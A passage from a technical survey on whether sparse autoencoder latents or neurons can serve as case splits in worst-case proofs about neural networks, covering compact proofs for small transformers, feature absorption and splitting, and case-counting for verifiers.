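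The failure shows that a real regularity in how neurons group inputs may not be enough for a proof. Cosets could still be useful as cases, since Wu and colleagues accept that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stronger than necessary. A list of active sparse features could also capture a real regularity without being enough for a proof, and it could miss the symmetry. If a sparse autoencoder learned a separate latent for each permutation, splitting on these latents would produce thousands of cases that are the same by symmetry.

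### Adding around a circle

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to a transformer with an MLP of 512 ReLU neurons. The network adds two numbers from 0 to 58 modulo 59. A verifier that splits on neuron phases would face up to 2⁵¹² conceivable activation patterns, although there are only 3,481 possible inputs.

Yip and colleagues found that each neuron mainly follows a wave with one frequency. Let a and b be the inputs, c a possible answer and ω the frequency, and let φ be the neuron's starting angle. Apart from a factor shared by all neurons of that frequency, the neuron adds approximately

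w · ReLU(cos(ω(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(ωc + 2φ)

to the score of c, where w is the neuron's weight. The starting angles are spread fairly evenly around the circle. The neurons' contributions therefore act like thin rectangles under a curve, with widths w, and their sum approximates the area

⅔ cos(ω(a + b − c)).

This is largest when c is the right answer. Changing a + b shifts the curve around the circle and relabels the answers, so the same formula holds for every input.

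The prover still has to bound the difference between the rectangles and the true area. Yip and colleagues write ReLU(t) as t/2 + |t|/2. The t/2 part is linear and easy to handle, so they concentrate on the |t|/2 part, whose curve has a slope of at most 2 for every a, b and c. A rectangle's height therefore differs from the curve by at most twice the distance from the angle where the neuron samples it. Adding these error bounds over all the neurons gives one bound for all inputs, without fixing the phase of any neuron.

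For the four frequencies in the model they studied most closely, the bound on the error was between 48% and 70% of the average size of the correct area. The actual error was only 3% to 5%. Errors from neighbouring rectangles that are too wide and too narrow partly cancel, but Yip and colleagues couldn't calculate this effect efficiently. They count any bound below 100% as informative. The bound applies to the error in the MLP's calculation, but doesn't guarantee how often the whole network gives the right answer.

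They then trained more networks, 151 in total. In 100 of these, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights. These 100 networks used 358 frequencies, counted separately for each network. For 295 of those frequencies, the actual errors were below 10%, and the median bound was 40%, compared with 85% for a naive bound. The explanation therefore helped in most of these 100 networks, but it didn't fit all the networks that had learned the task.

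### The work people had to do

In all three studies, people found the regularities and proved the theorems by hand. The tasks had simple mathematical answers, which made it easier to guess what the network was doing. The networks were also small enough to check on every input, and Gross and colleagues chose four numbers because that was the longest input they could check exhaustively. Their max-of-four network had no MLP or layer normalisation, a rescaling step that most language models use. These results make it plausible that understanding a network can produce good cases, but none of the studies tested whether a sparse autoencoder would find them.

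Some of this work can be reused. Gross and colleagues developed their explanation on one model, then applied their strategies to the other 150 models and to 604 more trained with longer inputs or a larger vocabulary. They also expect the theorem about repeated tokens to apply to other tasks in which a network must pick one item from a list. A network that uses a different mechanism would need a new theorem, as the networks that combine permutations did.

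Few studies have used the method. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a framework for judging interpretability research, cites three, by Gross et al., Wu et al., and, most recently, Jaburi et al. A later paper, *Interactions between crosscoder features*, uses learned latents in place of the hand-made explanation.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, start instead from an observation about attention on a single input, such as which tokens receive the most weight, and certify how far it remains true when the input changes within a fixed range. Their method propagates sets of possible values through the transformer and keeps the attention weights summing to exactly one, a constraint that would be lost if each weight had a separate interval. These certificates cover only the neighbourhood of one input, while the compact proofs of Gross and colleagues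 and of Wu and colleagues bound accuracy over every input.

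## Whether a sparse feature marks a case or a part of the computation

For the small transformers above, people worked out what the network computes and derived the cases from that. An SAE supplies latents without anyone having to understand the computation first. A latent may correspond to a variable that the network computes with, or only to a group of inputs that produce similar activations. A proof can use either, but a latent that only groups inputs has to pass a stricter test.

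### Two, four or twenty features

The essay cited earlier for its stronger and weaker senses of "feature" also places features on a spectrum. At one end, a feature is a single memorised data point. In the middle, it is a case, a group of inputs that the network treats similarly. At the other end, it is a true part of the algorithm, such as a variable that one layer computes and the next one reads. Theorists often skip the question of where a feature falls on this spectrum by choosing the features in advance, as in toy models.

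The essay's example is a network that classifies an image as containing a blue egg, a blue cube, a red egg or a red cube. Suppose one layer represents colour and shape, and the next layer uses both to determine the answer. It seems natural to describe the first layer with two features, but four directions, one for each type of object, describe it equally well. If people have examined the network on only twenty images, a list of what it does on each one is also an accurate description.

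Even in toy networks, the true parts of the algorithm can be hard to identify. Researchers first checked the MLP in the modular addition network on every input and concluded that it multiplied sines and cosines. They later hypothesized that it approximated (x + y)²/4 and (x − y)²/4 and subtracted the second from the first, which gives xy. Yip and colleagues then found that it approximates an integral.

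Splitting on which of the two features "red" and "cube" are active gives the same four cases as using one feature for each of the four object types. For example, the images in which both are active are exactly the red cubes. The two property features are more useful when a theorem concerns only colour, because two cases are then enough. They also help if the prover can bound the effect of each property separately and add the bounds.

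### The fat giraffe

The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq used another imaginary network to argue that SAEs find the wrong variables. Its first thirty layers turn a request for a drawing of an animal into fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length, and its next thirty draw whatever the numbers describe. An SAE trained on the later layers would probably have latents for "giraffe" and "elephant", and a larger one might have a latent for "fat giraffe". None of these is a variable in the drawing algorithm. If someone set the fifty numbers by hand to describe a unicorn, the network would draw one even if its training data contained no unicorns.

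The argument has four steps:

1. SAE training rewards accurate reconstruction from few active latents, regardless of how later layers use the activations.
2. One latent for a common combination can be sparser than a separate latent for each of its parts.
3. The network may compute with the parts.
4. An explanation in terms of the combinations can then be wrong about new inputs, even if it fits all the old ones.

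Simple arithmetic supports the second step. Suppose the egg-and-cube network has a direction of length 1 for each colour and each shape, all at right angles. An SAE with four latents can use them for red, blue, egg and cube. Every image then activates two latents at strength 1, so the sparsity penalty is proportional to 2. If the SAE instead uses its latents for the four object types, each image activates one latent at strength √2, or about 1.41. Both versions reconstruct every activation perfectly, but the penalty is 29% lower with object types. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* tested this effect in a network with only two hidden dimensions and found latents that stood for combinations of features.

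There is also evidence that SAE latents from a language model can be combinations. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and Bussmann (2025) trained a second SAE on the latent directions of a first. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), the first SAE had 49,152 latents from GPT-2 and the second had 2,304. The second explained 55.47% of the variance in the directions, using about four of its latents for each direction. In an earlier experiment of this kind, a latent for "Einstein" broke down into parts that included "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". This shows that the directions share components, but not that GPT-2 computes with those components, because the second SAE was trained without data on the model's behaviour.

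The effect may be weaker in language models than in the drawing network, which has only one task. A language model has a huge number of tasks but uses few of them on any given text. An SAE with a limited number of latents may not be able to give each of a thousand animals its own latent, so learning fifty attributes that are active together could reduce the total loss more. This argument is weaker for wider SAEs.

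The third step can also be true of one part of a network and false of another. Bushnaq gives the example of a language model with a thousand animal directions inside a space spanned by fifty attributes. One circuit looks up facts about elephants and reads the elephant direction, while another predicts allergies and reads furriness. Each set of features describes the whole activation, so adding the two descriptions would count everything twice. The elephant circuit looks simple in terms of animals, but the allergy circuit would have up to a thousand small connections to them. A prover might therefore do best to use animal features for one theorem and attribute features for another.

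### What a proof needs from a case

The essay accepts much of this criticism but argues that cases are useful even if they are not variables the network itself uses. If the network behaves similarly within each of the four object types, anyone checking a property can consider four types instead of every possible image. Software testers use equivalence partitioning for the same reason.

The fourth step is also less of a threat to a proof, since a wrong explanation can make a bound useless but not false. The unicorn is a greater danger because a split into known animals has no case for it, so a proof that covered only those animals would be incomplete.

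The reply depends on the network behaving similarly on every input in the case, including inputs nobody has looked at. The essay allows for minor properties, such as a slightly translucent surface, that also affect the answer. Suppose that on red eggs the correct answer scores higher than the highest-scoring wrong answer by a margin of 1 − 2t, where t is the translucency. If t is at most 0.3 in all the images examined, the margin is at least 0.4 and "red egg" looks like an excellent case. But if the theorem covers values of t up to 1, the margin can fall to −1. The prover then has to split the case again at t = 0.5, using a property that isn't in the list of object types.

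A worst-case proof doesn't strictly need the network to behave similarly across a case. The margin could range from 1 to 100 within a case, and the case would still be good if the prover could show with little computation that the margin never reaches zero. Whether a latent makes a good case can therefore depend on the theorem.

A latent's label is a poor guide to whether the latent marks a case or a part of the computation, since labels can look convincing even when the latents have learned very little. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built synthetic activations from known features and found that SAEs recovered only 9% of the features. They also compared trained SAEs with SAEs whose directions stayed fixed at random values. Shi and colleagues report that, in this comparison, a standard test of how well a written description predicts a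 latent's activity gave 0.90 for the trained SAEs and 0.87 for the random ones.

### Latents that change with width

If latents were parts of the algorithm, SAEs of different widths (numbers of latents) should find roughly the same ones. But a single latent in a small SAE often becomes several more specific latents in a larger one, which is called feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE for the language model Gemma 2 2B in which one latent responded to tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another to tokens starting with a capital "L". This does little harm to a proof, because the prover has two cases instead of one and can merge them if the difference doesn't matter.

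An SAE can also split a feature that has no real subdivisions. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which the data came from two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions, so there were only two true features. An SAE-like model with 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower training loss than the best one with two, for every sparsity penalty up to about 7. Makelov and colleagues also found that in GPT-2, one two-valued property, the position of a name in a sentence, was spread over at least ten latents. Each was active on a small group of prompts with no obvious common meaning. A prover that split on these latents would have at least ten cases, when two might be enough.

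Leask and Bussmann tested whether wider SAEs only add detail by moving latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one trained on the same activations. Adding all the latents that had no close match in the smaller SAE reduced its mean squared error by about 10%, so the smaller SAE had missed some information altogether. Narrow SAEs can also merge features that tend to occur together.

Results from different random starting points are more encouraging, at least for some SAEs. When Leask and Bussmann trained two SAEs with 3,072 latents each, 94% of the latents in one had a counterpart in the other with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Shi and colleagues also describe work by Gerasimov and colleagues in which the latents that reappeared in new training runs carried most of the useful signal. The other latents changed from run to run but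 lay in a smaller space that reappeared.

Instability counts heavily against treating latents as the network's own variables, because the latents change while the network stays the same. It is less serious for a case split, because a proof fixes one SAE and can use any valid split. But the length of the proof will depend on which SAE the prover uses, and knowledge about an unstable latent may not apply to a later SAE.

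### Latents that miss some of their inputs

Absorption is a more troublesome kind of splitting. A latent appears to track a general property but is inactive on some inputs that have it, because a more specific latent is active instead. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in a toy model with four known features and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then changed the data so that feature 1, present in 5% of inputs, appeared only together with feature 0, present in 25%. The latent for feature 0 became inactive whenever feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 represented both features.

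This again follows from the sparsity penalty, since the reconstruction is perfect with or without absorption. If each latent tracks its own feature at strength 1, the average total activation for the pair is 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30. With absorption, only one latent is active at a time, so the average falls to 0.25, or to 0.27 if every latent's direction must have length 1.

In Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues examined a latent that seemed to represent "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.81. It was active on most tokens starting with S but not on "short", which activated a latent of its own. The "short" latent pointed about a fifth as much in the "starts with S" direction as the main latent, but its activation was about five times as large, so it contributed a similar amount. Setting the "short" latent to zero sharply reduced the model's preference for the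 correct letter, but had little effect after the researchers removed its "starts with S" component.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the hundreds of SAEs they tested. The average rate reached about 35% in some SAEs and rose with width and sparsity. The measurement covers only first letters, works only up to layer 17 of the model and depends on thresholds chosen by hand. Chanin and colleagues think it underestimates absorption because it misses cases where several latents absorb a feature together. Shi and colleagues point out that nobody has estimated its false positives.

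Absorption matters most when a prover translates a theorem about words into cases about latents. Suppose the theorem covers all tokens that start with S, but the prover checks only inputs that activate the "starts with S" latent. The proof then leaves out absorbed tokens such as "short", so the theorem might be false even if every check passes. To avoid this, the prover has to define cases by which inputs activate each latent and add a case for every absorbing latent. If there were 1,000 tokens starting with S and each absorbing latent covered one of them, a 35% absorption rate would add 350 cases.

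### Latents that tile a curve

Some properties don't correspond to single directions. Engels and colleagues, as described by Shi and colleagues, found that several language models arrange the days of the week and the months in circles. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, swapping only the circular part of the activation between prompts reproduced most of the effect of swapping the whole layer. In GPT-2 small, the circles were just as clear, but the model answered only 8 of 49 questions about days correctly, so a clear representation isn't enough to show that the network computes with it.

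Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes how SAEs represent surfaces such as spheres, doughnuts and Möbius strips. Goodfire trained SAEs on synthetic data containing these shapes and varied how many latents could be active. At one extreme, called shattering, many latents tile the surface, each covering one spot. At the other, called compact capture, a few latents act as coordinates for the whole surface. Dilution falls in between, with latents covering partly overlapping regions of different sizes.

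Dilution has been observed in real language models. For example, one latent covers the cold end of a curve that represents temperature, and another covers the hot end. According to Shi and colleagues, the underlying study tested five kinds of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B, with two widths and three levels of sparsity. The reconstruction of a curved shape kept improving as more latents were used, even when their number was well above the dimension of the space containing the shape.

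Tiles are cases in the plainest sense, and how well they work depends on how precise the proof has to be. If m latents divide a circle of radius 1 into equal arcs, the furthest point in an arc is

2 sin(90°/m)

from the arc's centre. This is about 0.26 for 12 latents and 0.026 for 120, so ten times the precision takes ten times as many cases. On a two-dimensional surface it takes about a hundred times as many. For the seven days of the week this hardly matters, because seven cases cover every possibility exactly. For a continuous quantity such as temperature, coordinates would be better if the prover can bound the later layers as a function of them. Yip and colleagues did something similar when they bounded the error for every position on the circle at once.

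### The return to single neurons

In late 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up on single neurons too early. Nick Cammarata's October essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He thinks most apparent mixtures arise when a neuron's job grows in stages. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". He warns that the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as a single job.

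*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, published by Anthropic) examines what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for questions on two seemingly unrelated topics, a password-cracking tool and a Gospel. In both cases it promotes the answer "John", which is the name of the Gospel and part of the tool's name, John the Ripper. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Earlier that year, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that neurons can describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAEs do.

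If this is right, it removes one of the main reasons to expect learned latents to make better cases than neurons. Neurons are part of the network, so splitting on them leaves no reconstruction error to bound. In a ReLU network, a phase split would often have a meaning that people can state, which could help them choose which neurons to split first.

For current language models, the conclusion is weaker because their neurons usually aren't ReLUs. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied a model whose neurons compute

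SiLU(g) × u,

where g and u are two different linear functions of the layer's input and SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. Fixing the signs of g and u fixes the sign of the neuron's output, but the output is still a product of two varying quantities. If g can be anywhere from 0 to 10 and u from 0 to 5, the neuron's output can be anywhere from 0 to about 50, and no linear formula gives it exactly. These neurons have no phases that would turn the layer into a linear function.

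Zero may also be the wrong place to split. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are in the top or bottom 3% of their range. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero in the model's experts (its specialised sublayers) increased its average loss by only 2.9%. A split between strong and weak activations would therefore fit the neurons' meanings better than a split on sign. But a worst-case proof would still have to account for the weak activations, just as it had to account for the noise in the max-of-four network.

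A neuron's meaning may not precisely define a set of inputs either. In the companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that single neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A theorem about harmful text would still need another way to cover the examples the neuron misses.

Neurons can be readable and still be too numerous for case splits. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token if their loss may rise by at most 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Splitting on even a small fraction of these would give a prover too many combinations to check.

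The earlier example with a hundred pairs of neurons shows that this can happen even when each neuron has one simple role. Splitting on the shared direction s took far fewer cases than splitting on the neurons. An SAE latent that followed s closely would be better to split on than any of the neurons, whether or not the network used s as a variable of its own.

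## Turning sparse features into cases that cover every input

Suppose an SAE has learned one latent for "red" and another for "cube". These latents do not yet divide the inputs into cases. A red cube activates both, and a blue sphere activates neither. A faintly red cube and a bright red one activate the same latents at different strengths, and the network may treat them differently. The prover has to choose how to handle overlaps, activation strengths and inputs that activate neither latent, and these choices determine how many cases there are and how tight their bounds can be.

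### The regions that encoders cut

An SAE's encoder gives each latent a score, which is a linear function of the activation vector plus a constant, before applying ReLU or TopK. In a ReLU SAE, a latent is active wherever its score is positive, so the region where it is active is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. The boundaries of d latents cut activation space into at most 2ᵈ cells, one for each combination of active and inactive latents.

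A TopK encoder compares the scores with each other. In *SplInterp*, Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025) define a cell for each set S of K latents, containing the vectors for which every latent in S scores higher than every latent outside S. Within each cell of either encoder, the SAE is linear apart from a constant, just as a ReLU network is linear on each activation pattern.

Their definition uses strict inequalities, so a vector with tied scores at the cutoff falls in no cell. Such vectors have zero volume and random tests would almost never find one, but a worst-case proof must still cover them. Changing "higher than" to "at least as high as" includes them. Tied vectors then belong to several cells, but a worst-case proof is still valid when cells overlap.

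Under TopK, the region where a single latent is active is harder to search. With three latents and K = 2, the first is active unless both others score higher. Its region is therefore the union of two half-spaces, one where it scores higher than the second latent and one where it scores higher than the third. A linear program can search either half-space but not the union in one step. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and Lee, 2026) describes such regions in general as patches inside a half-space, because a latent can have a positive score and still be inactive when enough others score higher.

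These shapes limit which properties a latent can pick out. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) point out in *Projecting Assumptions* that a ReLU latent can isolate a property only if a flat boundary separates that property from everything else. If a network represents temperature along a line, one latent can mark "above 15 degrees" and another "below 25 degrees", but no single ReLU latent can mark the range from 15 to 25 degrees, so the prover has to combine both latents.

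A prover that needs only a partition can get one directly from k-means clustering, which picks k centres and assigns each vector to the nearest. Budd and colleagues show that SAEs generalise this method by allowing the reconstruction to vary within a cell. They also prove that, for fixed cells and a fixed number of directions in each, the most accurate reconstruction uses each cell's own mean and main directions of variation. An SAE gives up some of that accuracy so that a latent can keep the same meaning in every cell. This shared meaning could help the prover reuse work between cases, but it isn't needed to bound any one case.

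### Boundaries that miss the network's own

The SAE's cells depend only on its encoder, while the next layer's weights determine where that layer's neurons change phase. Nothing in SAE training makes these two sets of boundaries agree. For example, the earlier task was to prove that ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − x) never exceeds 1 when x and y are between 0 and 1. The only unstable neuron in that network, ReLU(y − x), changes phase along the diagonal y = x.

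In a ReLU SAE with one latent for x and one for y, both latents are active everywhere except on the edges, so splitting on them leaves the bound at 1.5. A TopK encoder with the same two latents and K = 1 splits activation space exactly along y = x, which fixes the neuron's phase on each side and completes the proof.

This two-case proof depends on the two scores having the same scale. If the encoder scores the second latent as 1.1y, the cut moves to x = 1.1y. Where x ≥ 1.1y, the neuron is inactive and the bound is 1. On the other side, y − x ranges from −1/11 to 1, so the chord bounds the output by (x + 11y + 1)/12, which reaches about 1.083 at x = y = 1. A 10% error in one score makes the proof fail, and the prover has to split the second case on the neuron's phase anyway.

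### Counting the cases

The main crosscoder in *Interactions between crosscoder features* has 1,536 latents and a BatchTopK setting of 20. If exactly 20 latents are active on each input, the number of possible active sets is

1,536! / (20! × 1,516!) ≈ 2 × 10⁴⁵.

BatchTopK fixes only the average number of active latents, so the true number of possible sets is larger still.

| Grouping | Number of groups |
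|---|---|
| Single latents | 1,536 |
| Pairs of latents | 1,178,880 |
| Sets of exactly 20 | about 2 × 10⁴⁵ |
| Sets of any size | about 2 × 10⁴⁶² |

A ReLU SAE with 1,536 latents on a 768-dimensional layer can produce just over half of all combinations of active and inactive latents, because it has only twice as many latents as the layer has dimensions. Geometry therefore rules out a much smaller share of combinations than it did in the example with 50 neurons in a five-dimensional space, where most were impossible.

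Even within a single active set, each of the 20 strengths can vary continuously. Dividing each strength's range in half would turn one case into 2²⁰, or about a million. This is why the smaller numbers in the table are attractive. A prover that could treat the latents one at a time, or in pairs, would need to bound about 1.2 million effects, but it would also have to bound the error from interactions among three or more latents.

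### One case per latent

The simplest fix is to make one case for each latent, containing the inputs that activate it, and a final case for inputs that activate none. These 1,537 cases cover every input, but an input with 20 active latents belongs to 20 of them. To avoid this overlap, the prover can assign each input to its highest-scoring latent and break ties by latent number. Some latent always has the highest score, so the final case is no longer needed.

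A bound in every case then proves the theorem for all inputs. Those bounds are hard to get, because knowing one active latent reveals little about the other 19 or about any of the strengths. Each "latent is active" case still contains about 2.5 × 10⁴³ possible active sets. This split is useful only if one latent mostly determines whether the property holds.

### One case per observed set

The prover can instead run the network on a dataset and make one case for each active set that occurs, so there are at most as many cases as data points. Each case is also much narrower, since the reconstruction depends on only 20 strengths. If the prover can bound a case, the bound holds for every activation vector with that active set, including vectors from new inputs.

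The bounds do not apply to sets that never occurred in the data. A billion observed sets would be about one in 2 × 10³⁶ of the possible ones. Most of the others may be unreachable, but sampling cannot establish this. Zhang and colleagues similarly distinguish separating a concept on the observed data from matching it throughout activation space. A latent can separate the concept perfectly on the observed data while its region also includes large areas with no data.

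A search tree can cover all the sets without listing them. *Verified Neural Compressed Sensing* (2024) concerns networks whose inputs are mostly zero. With 50 inputs, five of them nonzero, there are 2,118,760 possible patterns of nonzero positions. Splitting on whether the first input is zero would leave 1,906,884 of these, or 90%, in one branch. The method therefore branches on which input is the next nonzero one. The verifier closes a branch once its bound is good enough, without fixing the remaining nonzero positions.

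A prover could search active sets of latents in the same way and might close many branches early. But in the compressed sensing problem, the specification limits the number of nonzero inputs and requires each to be at least some ε, whereas SAE scores come from the layers below and can lie arbitrarily close to the cutoff. Even with a complete pattern, the verifier's bound may be too loose because the nonzero values still vary.

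### A few thresholds and a remainder

The third repair uses only a few latents. The prover chooses p of them and sets a threshold for each. The first case contains inputs where latent 1 is above its threshold. The second contains inputs where latent 1 is at or below its threshold and latent 2 is above its own, and so on. The last case, the remainder, contains inputs where all p latents are at or below their thresholds. These p + 1 cases cover every input by construction, even if the latents are meaningless.

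*BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) uses a two-sided version of this split to find which inputs lead to a given set of outputs. Its networks have polynomial activation functions instead of ReLUs. For each chosen neuron, the method calculates the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's input value over random network inputs, then defines a central interval extending four standard deviations either side of the mean. A neuron qualifies only if this interval is less than half as wide as the neuron's guaranteed range.

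Cutting each of p neurons into a centre and two tails would normally produce 3ᵖ cases. Albool and Shoukry instead nest the cuts:

1. The two tails of the first neuron become two cases.
2. The prover keeps the first neuron in its centre and makes two cases from the tails of the second.
3. It continues until one last case has every chosen neuron in its centre.

This gives at most 2p + 1 cases, or 21 for ten neurons instead of 59,049. The cases cover every input because any input either has every neuron in its centre or has a first neuron that falls outside. The random inputs only determine where to cut, so the proof remains valid even if an unlucky sample makes it slower.

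The same argument works for SAE latents. Albool and Shoukry estimate that each tail contains only about 0.003% of the volume of the region being split, so leaving one undecided hardly changes an approximation of a set of inputs. A worst-case proof, however, must settle every tail. The tails of the first neuron are particularly difficult because nothing restricts the other chosen neurons there.

The remainder has a similar weakness. If the chosen latents carry little of what matters for the theorem, this one case still contains nearly the whole original problem. The prover can then run an ordinary verifier on it.

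### Finite datasets and continuous regions

Coverage is easy when the theorem concerns a fixed list of data points. The proof in *Interactions between crosscoder features* is about average loss on such a list. For each point, it stores a vector of latent strengths, rebuilds the starting activations from that vector, and checks that they are close enough to the real activations. It does not record how the encoder calculated the vector, because any vector that passes the check is acceptable.

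This saves a lot of computation per point. Rebuilding 768 numbers from 20 latents takes about 15,000 multiplications, while running the crosscoder's encoder would take about 20 million, because it reads 768 numbers at each of 17 places in the model and computes 1,536 scores. With stored vectors, the proof also uses only the combinations of latents that occur, rather than all 2 × 10⁴⁵ possible combinations. But the theorem covers nothing outside the list, not even a story that differs from a listed one by one word.

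A continuous input region has infinitely many points, so the prover can't store a vector for each. If its cases cover all of activation space, they cover every activation the inputs can produce. If it leaves out some of those cases, it must also prove that no input in the region produces an activation in them, which requires bounds on all the layers below.

Loose bounds make this harder. Suppose a latent's score ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, but bound propagation gives −0.5 to 1.5. The latent is always active, but the prover can't rule out the inactive case. Thirty such latents in a ReLU SAE would leave about a billion combinations of active and inactive latents that the prover can't rule out from these bounds.

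Splitting on a crosscoder's features is also circular, because its scores depend on activations from every layer it reads. The prover would need bounds on the late layers to find out which active sets can occur, but those bounds were supposed to come from splitting on the active sets. Splitting on an SAE at one early layer would avoid this problem.

### What reconstructions and latents miss

Whichever split the prover uses, the network computes with the real activations, not the reconstruction, so each case needs an allowance for reconstruction error. *Interactions between crosscoder features* reports how much this error matters in a small model that writes children's stories. The measure is 1 if replacing activations with reconstructions does not increase the model's loss, and 0 if it increases the loss as much as removing the layer's features altogether. The average was above 0.9 in the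 first layer but only 0.13 in the last. Cases may therefore describe the final layer badly even if they are accurate for the early layers.

These averages are also a poor guide to the error on the worst input. If the mean squared error over a million points is 0.01, a single point could have a squared error of 10,000 and all the others zero. The prover can check the error at each stored data point directly, but for a continuous region it needs either a guaranteed bound, like those Ladner and Althoff computed for GPT-2, or a separate case for inputs whose error is too large.

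Latents also fail to activate on some inputs that match their apparent meaning. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often this happens in Gemma 2 2B. For each latent, they collected 15 texts that activated it and had a language model write ten similar ones. On average, between 92% and 94% of the new texts activated the latent in SAEs with about 65,000 latents, compared with between 85% and 87% in SAEs with about a million.

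Latents with a clear meaning also failed. In one of the widest SAEs, 1,347 of the tested latents scored at least 0.9 on an automated test of interpretability. Of these, 82 responded to at most half of the new texts, and 23 to at most a fifth. To check whether the new texts were bad examples, human judges took 62 that had failed to activate a latent and compared them with the original texts. They rated 79% as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of texts that had activated the latent.

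The averages may be too favourable because Tian and colleagues excluded latents that were active too rarely and those that often stopped responding when their own example texts were shortened. These exclusions removed 51% of latents at the smaller width and 79% at the larger one.

Small failure rates compound when a case requires several properties. If each of five latents is active on 86% of the texts with its property, and their misses are independent, all five are active on only about 47% of the texts with all five properties. As with absorbed tokens, the case "all five latents are active" would then leave out many texts that a person would say belong in it.

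### A learned direction that is slightly wrong

In the earlier example with a hundred pairs of neurons, splitting on the shared direction s proved y ≤ 1.15 with three cases. Suppose the prover has only a learned direction ŝ that is guaranteed to lie within ε of s on every input. It again uses interval propagation, but moves the thresholds from ±0.1 to ±(0.1 + ε) to allow for the error.

- If ŝ ≥ 0.1 + ε, then s ≥ 0.1, so all the phases are fixed and the bound is 1.1.
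- If ŝ ≤ −(0.1 + ε), the bound is 1.1 for the same reason.
- Otherwise s lies between −(0.1 + 2ε) and 0.1 + 2ε. Every zᵢ is then at most 0.2 + 2ε in size, and each pair is at most 0.4 + 4ε.

The middle bound stays within 1.15 only while ε ≤ 0.1875. Moving the thresholds inwards to ±(0.05 + ε) raises the outer bounds to exactly 1.15 and lowers the middle bound to 0.3 + 4ε, so three cases then suffice up to ε = 0.2125.

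For larger errors, the prover has to cut the middle range into strips. A strip of width w has a bound of 0.2 + 2ε + w, so w can be at most 0.95 − 2ε. The table gives the smallest number of cases if the prover splits only on ŝ.

| Guaranteed error ε | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 8 |
| 0.45 | 22 |
| 0.475 or more | No number is enough |

A moderate error therefore costs almost nothing, but beyond a certain point the direction can't finish the proof by itself.

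The proof has to use the largest possible error, which can be far bigger than the error on typical data. Suppose ŝ is the plain average of the hundred zᵢ. It differs from s by 0.1 times the average of the rᵢ, so ε is 0.1. Now suppose training instead gives half of the zᵢ a weight of 0.06 and the other half a weight of −0.04. The weights still sum to 1, and with independent uniform inputs the standard deviation of the error is only about 0.03. But if every rᵢ has the same sign as its weight, the errors can add up to 0.5, so this direction would fail in the proof despite doing very well in a test on random data.

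Worst-case error also weakens the argument for learning a direction. The single value z₁ differs from s by at most 0.1, the same guarantee as for the average of all hundred values. Splitting z₁ at −0.2 and 0.2 therefore proves the theorem with three cases, provided that the prover uses the constraint on z₁ to bound s. The earlier split on neuron signs needed 150 cases because it always cut at zero. In this example, an ordinary neuron with better thresholds works as well as the average. A learned direction would have an advantage only if its guaranteed error were smaller than that of every individual neuron.

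### Learned cases inside a verifier

A limited search found no experiment in which a verifier could split on SAE latents or any other learned directions. The closest experiments used learned patterns of neurons.

In *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) ran one of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which has six hidden layers of 50 neurons each, on 384,221 inputs and recorded which neurons were active. For each layer, they trained a decision tree to predict the network's advice from which of that layer's neurons were active. Each path through the tree gives a pattern, such as "neuron 3 is active and neuron 17 is inactive", that predicts one piece of advice. Training the trees for all the layers took 4.5 minutes.

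A single pattern at layer 5 split one proof into two steps. The theorem was that every input in a certain region leads to the advice "clear of conflict". The verifier Reluplex first had to prove that the pattern guarantees this advice, and then that every input in the region produces the pattern. The second step is the coverage proof that a continuous region requires.

The first step took 5 minutes and the second 2, compared with 31 minutes for proving the theorem directly. The saving is still substantial after adding the time spent learning the patterns. However, the original pattern was too weak, so Gopinath and colleagues had to strengthen it by constraining 48 neurons at layer 5. The final case therefore fixed almost the whole layer and was no longer a short description of what the inputs had in common.

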